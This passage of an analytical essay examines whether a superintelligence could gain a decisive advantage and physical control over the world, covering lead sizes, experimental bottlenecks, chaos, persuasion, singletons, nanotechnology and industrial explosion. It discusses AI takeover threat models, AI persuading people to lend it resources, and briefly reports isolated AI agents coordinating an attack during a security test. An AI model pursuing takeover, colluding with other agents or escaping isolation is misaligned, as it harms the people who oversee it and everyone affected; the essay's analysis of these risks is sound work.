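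Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. A system with all six superpowers he lists would be very hard to stop, almost by definition. But a superintelligence only has to meet the much lower standard of exceeding the best people in each field. A program could be a better hacker than any person and still fail against thousands of security experts with good AI systems. Bostrom therefore needs a further assumption, about how far rivals have fallen behind, to get from superintelligence to superpowers.

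In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, even though nobody can say in advance how. Yudkowsky often compares this to chess, where a beginner can't predict a champion's moves but can predict who will win. The comparison partly reconciles step 4 with the event horizon school's claim that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do.

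However, chess players start with equal forces. A champion who had only a king would lose to any competent player with a full set of pieces. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to acquire the resources it needs fairly easily. The book's online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, suggests that AI companies might put their systems in charge of fleets of robots. It adds that a superintelligence might not need robots, since a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory could be enough.

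### How large the lead has to be

A decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the leading project and its rivals. In Bostrom's historical examples, as Katja Grace (2014) summarizes them in *Superintelligence 7*, the leaders were a few months to a few years ahead. The value of such a lead depends on how fast the technology improves. If capability doubles every D months, a project that is L months ahead is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the next one.

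| Ability doubles every | One-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| year | 1.06 times | 1.4 times |
| six months | 1.1 times | 2 times |
| month | 2 times | 64 times |
| week | 20 times | 67 million times |

Bostrom's argument is strongest in the bottom row. There, a rival could be well into its own takeoff when the leader reaches superintelligence and still be too far behind to catch up. In the top two rows, a six-month lead is useful but falls far short of world domination. The lead also shrinks if rivals can copy or steal the leader's methods. Grace adds that until a system does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the outside world, so the outside world is probably improving about as fast as the system.

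The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a sceptical view in Grace's post. He argued that new technologies normally spread, because an inventor earns more by selling a technology than by keeping it, and that a small team with better technology will do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its advantage is enormous. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Its work would then be worth $10 trillion a year, or about an eighth of world output at the time.

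This requirement is much lower now. A company that spends $100 billion a year, roughly what Amazon's cloud business planned to invest in 2025, would need a hundredfold gain to reach $10 trillion. But its main rivals have budgets of a similar size and would be using AI too.

One reader replied that a project would not need to outproduce the rest of the world, because it could overpower a few armies or steal what others produce. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate a very productive company's assets than the company was to get away with stealing theirs.

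The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the usual example of a small group overcoming a large civilization. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* recounts that Francisco Pizarro had only a few hundred Spaniards when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa and took over an empire of millions. Disease had already weakened the Incas, who were also fighting a civil war. In Grace's discussion, one reader pointed out that many local people joined the Spaniards. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also find allies. A takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

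That is a good answer to anyone who imagines a war between people and robots, but the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Incas. They had steel, horses and guns, which other people had developed over many centuries. The conquest is evidence that a small group with better technology can defeat a large one. It would support step 4 only if a superintelligence could develop such technology quickly and get hold of it.

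The United States had a different kind of lead after 1945. For four years it was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not use them to take over the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that many of the things that stop people from exploiting such an advantage would not apply to an AI. For example, most people would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might accept. This explains why an AI might attempt a takeover when the United States did not, but it doesn't show that the attempt would succeed. A reader in Grace's group doubted that the few bombs available in 1945 would have defeated the Soviet Union, which had recovered after losing much of its army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

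### Thinking and experimenting

Kevin Kelly argues that a superintelligence would be slow to develop new technology, however fast it could think. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he accepts that a machine more intelligent than people may well exist before 2045, but says "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the existing papers, because they lack the necessary data. Someone has to do the experiments, and those on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Computers can simulate a cell at high speed, but researchers would then have to check the simulation against real cells.

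Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* takes a position between Kelly's and the idea of an instant singularity. He borrows the concept of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a project may gain little from more intelligence if it lacks something else. He lists five limiting factors:

- The outside world has its own speed, as cells and animals do in experiments.
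- Data may not exist, as in particle physics.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict.
- Laws, habits and other human constraints get in the way.
- The laws of physics allow no exceptions.

Amodei nevertheless expects very large gains. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Important discoveries also tend to come from a few people, often the same ones repeatedly. Amodei infers that someone clever enough could already make many more discoveries, and that a larger number of talented researchers could speed up the major ones in biology at least tenfold.

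An example shows where he and Kelly disagree. Suppose a project needs ten one-month experiments, done one after another, and researchers think for two months before each. The project takes 30 months. If they thought a hundred times as fast, it would take a little over ten months, and no further increase in speed could bring it below ten. But if they also thought better and needed only four well-chosen experiments, it would take about four months. Kelly is right that experiments set a minimum time, but a better researcher can lower that minimum by needing fewer of them.

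Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns this into a model. A researcher repeatedly chooses a hypothesis to test. With probability β the choice is a good one, and otherwise it is random. If a share r of all hypotheses is good, the chance of choosing a good one is

π = β + (1 − β) × r

Luuk gives a superintelligence a β of 0.9 and an ordinary researcher 0.1. If 5% of hypotheses are good, their chances of choosing a good one are 0.905 and 0.145, so the superintelligence makes progress 6.2 times as fast. If half of them are good, it is only 1.7 times as fast, because even random choices often succeed. The ratio cannot exceed 0.9 / 0.1, or nine.

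That ceiling depends entirely on the assumed values. With a β of 0.001 for the ordinary researcher, the ceiling would be 900, and nobody knows the value for people. The model's results on waiting times are more useful. In Luuk's simulations, a researcher who always chose the best available hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, as in software. When each test took a hundred times as long, the same researcher needed 902 units. The model also assumes that researchers test one hypothesis at a time, but real laboratories test several at once.

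Amodei expects the first powerful AI to run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people, roughly the number of professional researchers in the world. Some readers of *Machines of Loving Grace* thought he was too cautious because he concentrates on systems only somewhat better than the best people. They argued that AI could put more thought into getting around a bottleneck than civilization has ever given to any subject. One expected experiments to go at least ten times as fast if AI used humanlike robots instead of working through people. Amodei writes in a footnote that AI will keep getting smarter, but that other factors will increasingly limit what this achieves.

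Simulation has already achieved more than Kelly expected. As an example of thinkism, he quoted a scenario in which an AI solves the protein folding problem in a few hours. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of most proteins in minutes. But Kelly was right about the need for data, because AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment over about fifty years.

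A dispute in September 2026 raised the same issue. Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude's contribution rested partly on the group's work, though Claude may still have found something the group had missed.

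### Why prediction runs out

Amodei's example of a chaotic system is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects under one another's gravity. Tiny errors in the starting positions grow exponentially, as they do in weather forecasts. Suppose an error in today's temperature doubles every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once it is wrong by four degrees. A forecast with an initial error of e degrees then lasts 2 × log₂(4 / e) days.

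| Error in today's measurements | Length of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 1/8 of a degree | 10 days |
| 1/256 of a degree | 20 days |
| 1/8,192 of a degree | 30 days |
| 1/262,144 of a degree | 40 days |

Each extra ten days of weather forecasting requires measurements 32 times as precise, all over the world. Intelligence can't replace those measurements, since two states of the atmosphere that give identical readings will lead to different weather. Very small errors grow faster than large ones, so the real limit on forecasts is even stricter, and meteorologists generally put it at about two weeks.

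This means that even a superintelligence could not predict the weather, or anything that depends closely on it, a year in advance. It could still have an advantage if it saw further ahead than its rivals. In June 1944, Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the storms over the English Channel, and the Normandy landings went ahead. The Germans had few weather reports from the Atlantic and did not expect an invasion in such weather. A day or two of foresight was very valuable to the Allies, though it came from better data, not greater intelligence.

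People can also control things they cannot predict. A pilot lands in gusty wind by correcting for each gust as it comes, and a machine that reacts faster can do this better.

### Why search runs out

The other limit is that some problems have too many possible answers to check. Suppose a designer has a list of parts and wants to know which combination works best. Each part is either in or out, so each additional part doubles the number of combinations, and n parts give 2^n. The table shows how long Colossus, at 2 × 10^20 operations per second, would take to check them all if each check took one operation.

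| Parts | Colossus | A machine a million times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 6 seconds | 6 millionths of a second |
| 80 | 1.7 hours | 6 thousandths of a second |
| 90 | 72 days | 6 seconds |
| 100 | 200 years | 1.8 hours |
| 120 | 210 million years | 210 years |

A million times as much computing power lets the designer add only about 20 parts. For the same reason, nobody will break modern encryption by trying every key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and Colossus would need about 54 billion years to try them all.

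Intelligence is largely the ability to solve problems without checking every possibility. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, the number of possible routes grows faster than if it doubled with each added city. Mathematicians nevertheless found the shortest route through 85,900 points in 2006, and proved that no other was shorter, using methods that ruled out enormous numbers of routes at once. Most computer scientists believe that no shortcut works for every problem of this kind, although nobody has proved it.

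In practice, a good answer is usually enough. The best Go programs examine a tiny fraction of the possible games and still beat every human player. Hackers tend to steal passwords or exploit programming mistakes instead of attacking the encryption itself. The difficulty of search limits how close anyone can get to perfection, but people are probably a long way from it in most fields.

### Intelligence and power

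In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) think the argument is wrong to focus on intelligence. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but remained tools. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they replace intelligence with two concepts, capability and power. Power is the ability to change one's environment, and people have gained most of theirs from technology. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people assisted by AI. They expect people and organizations to remain in control, and human work to consist increasingly of directing AI.

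An exchange in the reading group *Superintelligence 8* illustrates the difference between capability and power. One participant worried about an AI so good at trading shares that it ended up owning much of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets first, and buyers would have to turn up in person and sign on paper. The AI's advantage would last only as long as others allowed the trading to continue.

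Narayanan and Kapoor's argument assumes that people keep adding something to their partnership with AI, but chess suggests they may not. A participant in Grace's discussion mentioned a match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by the program Rybka, lost 3.5 to 0.5 to the stronger program Stockfish. Rybka was rated 240 points below Stockfish, so it would be expected to score about 0.8 points in four games by itself. Four games prove little, but there is no sign that the grandmaster helped. Running a company is less predictable than chess, so people may remain useful there for longer.

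*AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. This limited point is correct. Electricity also spread slowly, but it could not take over decisions about how it was used, as AI might.

Luuk agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that control matters more than intelligence, and his simulations require approval for certain actions. In software, these approvals reduced the superintelligence's advantage over an ordinary researcher from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Delays affect the superintelligence more than the researcher because it wastes so little time elsewhere. He says companies have commercial reasons to remove such checks, because approvals slow them down and AI systems are more useful when they can do more on their own.

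Intelligence therefore doesn't automatically give an AI power, but people can hand power to it. A company that lets AI run its laboratories, accounts and computers has given it power, whatever the legal position. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which people choose not to do this, or do it carefully, and their argument depends on people making that choice.

### Persuading people to help

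An AI without hands or legal authority could try to persuade people to use theirs on its behalf. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

Hackenburg and colleagues published the best evidence so far in June 2026, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In their experiments, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

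These results make it hard to argue that people are already close to the limit of persuasive skill. They don't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because people who give to charity may feel they are acting in line with their own values. Getting someone to open a laboratory to an AI is a bigger request. Luuk argues that one conversation should never be enough for this, since a well-run organization requires several people to approve important actions and checks their identities separately. However, an AI talking to millions of people needs only a few to agree, and it can look for organizations that are not well run. Some people would need no persuading, because they would expect to profit.

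### One system or many

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. Bostrom's examples include a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A singleton may contain many independent people with different goals, and it could be good or bad. One major benefit, in his view, is that it could stop arms races and solve other problems that require global cooperation. He sees the main danger as a bad singleton that would have no rivals to limit the damage and might use surveillance to last forever.

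Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He points to a long trend from small bands to city-states, nations and international organizations. This trend is weak evidence, because power has also broken up at times. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because empires collapsed. Bostrom also argues that technologies such as better surveillance and AI could help a singleton form, while cryptography could make it harder.

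According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom believes that a patient, well-coordinated singleton with merely human intelligence could eventually take over much of the reachable universe. Once a singleton exists, its lack of opponents matters more than its intelligence.

Grace points out that AI could become far more capable than all of humanity without any single actor gaining a decisive advantage. Copies of the AI might belong to thousands of companies, governments and private owners who use them for different purposes, as usually happens with a new technology. Writing, for example, made people much better at acquiring knowledge, but she says its inventor would have been foolish to keep it secret in the hope of taking over the world. AI companies also have a reason to sell access to their systems, because they need customers' money to pay for computers, although they can keep their best systems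 for themselves.

Governments would also try to prevent a single winner. Bostrom expects them to monitor or take over leading projects if they see an intelligence explosion coming, and a country that feared a rival's project might sabotage it. Both responses depend on governments recognising the threat in time. Large data centres are easy to find, but a small secret project might not be, and officials might not take the danger seriously.

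AI systems may act together even if they have different owners. Copies of the same AI could share goals and work together more loyally than any human organization. In July 2026, hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. Grace's argument therefore holds only if owners can keep control of their own systems.

Even if no AI ever gets far ahead of the others, people could still lose most of their power. Humans never formed a singleton, yet the fate of gorillas depends on them. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide within seconds, and an army may face the same pressure. If enough organizations hand over decisions, machines could end up making most of the important ones without any single machine gaining a decisive advantage. This could happen over decades, without a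 rapid takeoff or a secret plan. People would have many chances to stop it, but at each stage the first organizations to stop handing over decisions would be at a disadvantage.

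## Control over matter and its physical limits

Step 5 holds that a superintelligence would soon invent tools that give it practically unlimited control over matter. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra, who expects a population of superhuman AI systems to develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI could quickly become far more capable than human experts once it automates AI research, but points out that almost nobody has worked out how hard such technologies would be to develop.

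### Drexler's assemblers

The engineer K. Eric Drexler has worked on molecular manufacturing since 1981. Chemists usually mix enormous numbers of molecules and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed machines that would bring chosen molecules together mechanically, so that each reaction happens exactly where the designer wants it. He calls this process mechanosynthesis, and he named the machines assemblers in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. According to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, he expected assemblers to "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern".

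A single assembler would be almost useless, because everyday objects contain so many atoms. Drexler thinks mechanosynthesis could run at about a million steps per second. A gram of carbon has 5 × 10^22 atoms, so an assembler placing one atom per step would need 1.6 billion years to build it.

Self-replication removes this problem. Suppose an assembler made of a billion atoms can copy itself by placing a million atoms per second. Each copy then takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After 46 doublings, which take 13 hours, there is more than a gram of assemblers, and they can start building something else. If they kept copying themselves instead, they would outweigh the Earth about 26 hours later. They would run out of raw materials and energy long before that, but the example explains why Drexler himself warned in 1986 that replicating assemblers could threaten life on Earth.

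He later preferred a desktop "nanofactory" to microscopic machines that roam and copy themselves. In a nanofactory, tiny machines fixed in place assemble molecules into small parts, and larger machines join those into bigger ones. A nanofactory could still build another nanofactory, so production could grow exponentially, but no part of it would have to survive and reproduce in the open.

K. Eric Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*, which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT, describes the physics of a factory made of molecular machines, including how the machines would carry out reactions, move parts, limit errors and cope with broken components. The book also calculates how size affects output. An arm one-millionth as long covers a millionth of the distance in each movement, so at the same speed it can repeat the movement a million times as often. A kilogram of these tiny machines could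 therefore produce a million times as much per hour as a kilogram of ordinary ones.

Another calculation concerns heat, which makes every molecule jiggle. The tip of an arm with stiffness k wobbles by about

√(k_B × T / k)

where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, k_B × T is about 4 × 10^-21 joules. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the tip wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres (billionths of a metre), roughly a seventh of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. A stiff enough arm would therefore rarely miss its target.

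These calculations describe how well a nanofactory would work if somebody had one. They say much less about how to build the first.

### The exchange with Smalley

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, wrote in a 2001 article that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world" (quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). Two years later, he and Drexler debated the claim in four letters, which Chemical & Engineering News printed as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

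In a 2001 article, Smalley raised two problems, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". He assumed that a machine would need a separate finger to control each atom near the reaction. Because fingers are also made of atoms, he argued, there would not be enough room for them all, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. He wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". The passage is preserved on the website of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded.

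Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. Smalley replied that a molecule contains several atoms, so controlling it would take even more fingers. Drexler's argument is stronger, because enzymes (proteins that speed up reactions in living things) and ribosomes (the molecular machines that build proteins) control reactions precisely without gripping every atom.

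Smalley then agreed that a machine with enzyme-like tools could do precise chemistry, but asked where it would get them and how it would detect damaged ones. He also claimed that enzymes work only in water, and that because life in water can't produce steel, copper or a silicon crystal, an assembler that depended on enzymes could never build a laser or a radio.

Drexler's nanofactories would not contain enzymes. He pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without them, and he wanted to add mechanical positioning to these methods. In a 2004 letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water. Smalley also overstated how much enzymes need water, since chemists have used some of them in almost water-free solvents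 since the 1980s. But placing each carbon atom where a designer wants it is much harder than making diamond from hot gas, and Drexler had no working example of a tool that does it.

Smalley's best objection, in his last letter, is that if a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but usually not in the desired way. Many atoms move at once during a reaction, and they have to follow a particular path. An arm that can only push, pull and turn does not control enough of that motion. Smalley compared this to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together, and he expected very few reactions to work reliably.

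Drexler had already written that if a reaction gives the wrong product, the designer has to change the conditions or choose a different product. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that many reactions will work. Only experiments could settle how many do and how often they fail.

In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) sided with Drexler and predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, clean up the environment and overcome disease. Three years of the decade remain, and these tools have not appeared.

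### The National Research Council's verdict

In a 2003 law, Congress asked for an official opinion, but only on whether molecular self-assembly could be used to manufacture things. In self-assembly, molecules with matching shapes drift until they meet and stick together. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) found this feasible for materials and simple devices. For example, the roughly 55 proteins and several RNA molecules of a bacterial ribosome can assemble themselves in a test tube.

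Simple self-assembly, however, cannot correct mistakes. If each join has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, an object with n joins has a (1 − 0.000001)^n chance of being flawless, which is 37% for a million joins and about one in 22,000 for ten million. Anything large would need ways to find, repair or tolerate errors, as living cells do. Drexler's designs include spare parts for this reason.

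The committee also considered Drexler's much more ambitious proposals. It found that they relied on accepted science but described tools that did not exist. A calculation can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems would eventually be, and recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

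The committee neither confirmed nor refuted Drexler's claims. It placed his work in the same tradition as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and later studies of "space elevators", cables reaching from the ground into orbit. A rocket first reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. Epoch AI also uses Tsiolkovsky to argue that careful engineering studies can anticipate technology by decades, though it admits it picked successful examples.

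### Proteins, DNA and single atoms since 2006

Protein design has advanced furthest since then. The biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins that do not exist in nature. AI programs can now generate designs for proteins with a requested shape, and in 2025 Baker's group reported enzymes, designed from scratch, that carry out a reaction with several steps. This partly answers Smalley's question about where an assembler would get the right enzyme, but not his complaint that enzymes can't make steel.

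DNA is weaker than most engineering materials but easier to program, because its strands pair according to simple rules. Researchers can design strands that fold themselves into almost any shape about 100 nanometres across. In 2023 a group at New York University described a DNA robot of this size that grabs parts, lines them up for joining, and releases the product. The robot can also copy itself, but it needs a supply of prepared DNA pieces, and the researchers have to drive each cycle with heat and ultraviolet light. A nanofactory would have to work with much smaller pieces and stronger materials.

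Building with single atoms is also possible, though slow. In a 2004 experiment described by the National Research Council, Australian physicists used a needle with an atomically sharp tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, then put single phosphorus atoms into the silicon at those places. In December 2025, Silicon Quantum Computing, a company that came out of this research, reported a small quantum processor that stores information in nine phosphorus atoms. The method comes close to the precision Drexler had in mind, but it still makes one tiny device at a time, and it adds atoms to a crystal rather than building a machine out of them.

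Ordinary chip-making has approached atomic dimensions more slowly than it would have at its earlier pace. The National Research Council calculated that if the smallest features kept halving in size every five years, industry would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years. Wires on chips were 90 nanometres wide in 2005, so at that rate they would have been less than 6 nanometres wide by 2025, but the narrowest were still about twice that width.

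Between them, these methods can place atoms precisely, make custom molecular tools and build a simple replicator, but none does all three with strong materials at industrial speed. AI may help find a method that does, as it has helped with proteins, but someone would still have to test the reactions that Smalley and Drexler argued about.

### Factories that build factories

A rapid expansion of physical power may not need nanotechnology. Ordinary factories already make the parts for other factories, and people do the work that connects them. If AI systems and robots could do this work, the whole industrial system could copy itself.

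In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide such an "industrial explosion" into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without human labor, and finally production shifts to atomically precise manufacturing. In a 2025 study for Forethought, Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated that better direction of human workers could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They thought fully automated factories using current technology could double about once a year, and nanotechnology might eventually cut the doubling time to days or weeks.

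Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure for automated factories in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used government tables that record what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017. In his model, he replaced the workers with robots and computers and calculated how fast the system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

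If a machine takes T years to produce everything that goes into a second one, the stock of machines can grow by at most 1/T a year, and at that rate it doubles in about 0.69 × T years. Binder did the same calculation for all industries together and found that output could double roughly every year. It would still double in well under two years after allowing for construction delays, and in 20 months if people consumed half the output.

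The robots hardly affect this calculation. A $30,000 robot that works day and night in place of workers paid $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks. Factories, machine tools and power stations take much longer to reproduce. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes and extra factories are little use without people to work in them.

Binder doesn't expect growth to reach this pace immediately. The present economy makes many consumer goods and few machine tools, so he estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

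Robot production is still small. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Production of robotic arms, which do useful work, was about 570,000 a year and doubling only every eight years.

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. New factories would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Precision gearboxes would be the scarcest parts, and each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. These figures assume that people run the factories, so they cover how an industrial explosion might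 start but not how fast it could become.

A reader of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* raised the most serious objection, that chip factories might be too complicated to double every year. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the capital the economy needs, but he admitted that he had not studied this in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of his broader industries. A small share of capital does not rule out a bottleneck, because even a cheap part can stop production if nobody can make it quickly enough.

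His calculation also assumes that machines can do the jobs. He argues that if machines lacked a few skills, it would not matter much at first, because people could move into the remaining jobs. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

### How fast an energy supply can copy itself

With better technology, energy would be the limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* starts from the time a power system takes to generate as much energy as was used to build it. In an economy that ran entirely on today's solar panels, this would be about 1.6 years, longer than for any other industry in the comparison. By the formula above, the doubling time would be at least 13 months.

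Most of the material in a solar panel serves to make it last for decades. Binder designed one to last a single year, a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre that robots would unroll over the ground like a farmer's plastic sheeting. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, this system would generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. When the factories and the time needed to build them are included, the system could double every 16 days. Across his different designs and assumptions about delays, the minimum doubling time is between about ten days and a month.

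This limit applies only to energy. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips might take longer to reproduce, because they need longer supply chains. The design also relies on solar cells and a battery catalyst that nobody has yet shown to be durable enough at scale.

Nanotechnology would not avoid the energy limit, since tiny machines that store electricity overnight or send it across a country need batteries and cables too. The doubling time could fall to several days only if the machines did everything on the spot. Some algae double every couple of hours, but they don't generate electricity or build anything large.

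### Two examples of repeated doubling

Emily Elhacham and colleagues estimated that everything people have made, from roads and buildings to phones, had a mass of about 1.1 trillion tonnes in 2020. A robot industry weighing a million tonnes would need to grow by a factor of 1.1 million to match that, which would take about twenty doublings (2^20 is 1,048,576).

World energy use is about 18 terawatts (trillion watts). The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with a radius of 6,371 kilometres, and each square metre of that disc receives 1,361 watts. The total is 174,000 terawatts, about 9,600 times what people use. Energy use would reach that total after just over thirteen doublings.

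| Time per doubling | Robot industry matches everything people have made | Energy use matches all sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 40 years | 26 years |
| 1 year | 20 years | 13 years |
| 16 days | 11 months | 7 months |
| 1 week | 20 weeks | 13 weeks |

The arithmetic is right, but the starting point of the first example is doubtful. The world already has more than four million industrial robots, with a combined weight of probably over a million tonnes. They can't reproduce, because a self-sufficient industry also needs mines, smelters, chip factories and power stations. Nobody knows how small such an industry could be. If it had to weigh a billion tonnes, only ten doublings would remain, but people would have to build the first billion tonnes by other means.

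The last doubling would also require half a trillion tonnes of new material. People currently extract about 100 billion tonnes a year, so extraction would have to run at five times the present rate if each doubling took a year, and at more than a hundred times the present rate if each took 16 days.

The second example puts the limit too late, because nobody can capture all the sunlight. The atmosphere and clouds reflect or absorb part of it, most of the rest falls on the oceans, and even good panels convert only about a quarter of what reaches them. Binder estimates that covering all the land on Earth would yield 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings from today. Doing so would also leave nowhere to grow food. His design would run short of some materials much earlier. At about 100 terawatts, after two or three doublings, it would need more iodine and caesium than the known reserves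 contain. He expects engineers could get iodine from seawater and do without caesium.

Nuclear energy would not raise the limit by much. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and reactors add to the heat the Earth already receives, while solar panels mostly redirect it. After seven doublings of energy use, reactors would release 4.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, slightly more than the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

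### The ceilings set by physics

Physics also limits how energy-efficient computers can become. Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, which Carlsmith applied to the brain, is k_B × T × ln 2, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A current server with eight AI chips performs about 3 × 10^16 operations per second on 12 kilowatts, or 4 × 10^-13 joules per operation. If each operation erases about a hundred bits, the server uses 1.4 million times the minimum energy. Its efficiency could then double about twenty times before reaching the limit, which would take 47 years at the recent pace of one doubling every 28 months.

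This limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erases any could in principle use less energy. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done without discarding information, but nobody has built a practical computer that takes advantage of this.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd derives a much higher ceiling from quantum mechanics. Switching a bit means moving a physical system from one state to a clearly different one, and a system with energy E needs at least πħ / 2E seconds for that, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

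2E / πħ operations per second

however its designers arrange the parts. By E = mc², one kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules, so it cannot perform more than 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

A computer could reach this figure only by turning its entire mass into energy and using all of that energy for calculation, at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees. Ordinary computers are so much slower because nearly all their energy remains in the mass of their particles, and because they use billions of electrons to store each bit. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach the limit, although small quantum computers already switch single bits as fast as the energy used for switching allows.

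The speed of light is a much tighter constraint, because some technology is already close to it.

| | Limit | Present technology | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy to erase 100 bits | 2.9 × 10^-19 joules | 4 × 10^-13 joules | 1.4 million times |
| Operations per second for one kilogram | 5.4 × 10^50 | about 2 × 10^14 | about 10^36 times |
| Speed of a signal | 300,000 km/s | 200,000 km/s in optical fibre | 1.5 times |
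| Speed of a spacecraft | just under 300,000 km/s | 192 km/s | 1,600 times |

A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth's surface. To a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person, this delay would seem like nearly 19 hours. A superintelligence spread over the planet would therefore have to work more like a group of people who write to each other than like one brain.

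The speed of light also ends exponential growth. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, which allows another 31 doublings. If energy use doubled every year from now on, it would reach the Sun's entire output in 44 years. The next star is more than four light years away, so even a spacecraft travelling at almost the speed of light would arrive four doublings too late. After that, a civilization could expand no faster than a sphere whose radius grows at the speed of light. Its volume doubles each time the radius grows by 26%, which takes 260 years at a radius of 1,000 light years and longer for every later doubling.

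### Three meanings of "godlike"

People who call a superintelligence "godlike" may mean that it would have no limits, that it could do anything physics permits, or that it could do far more than humans can now.

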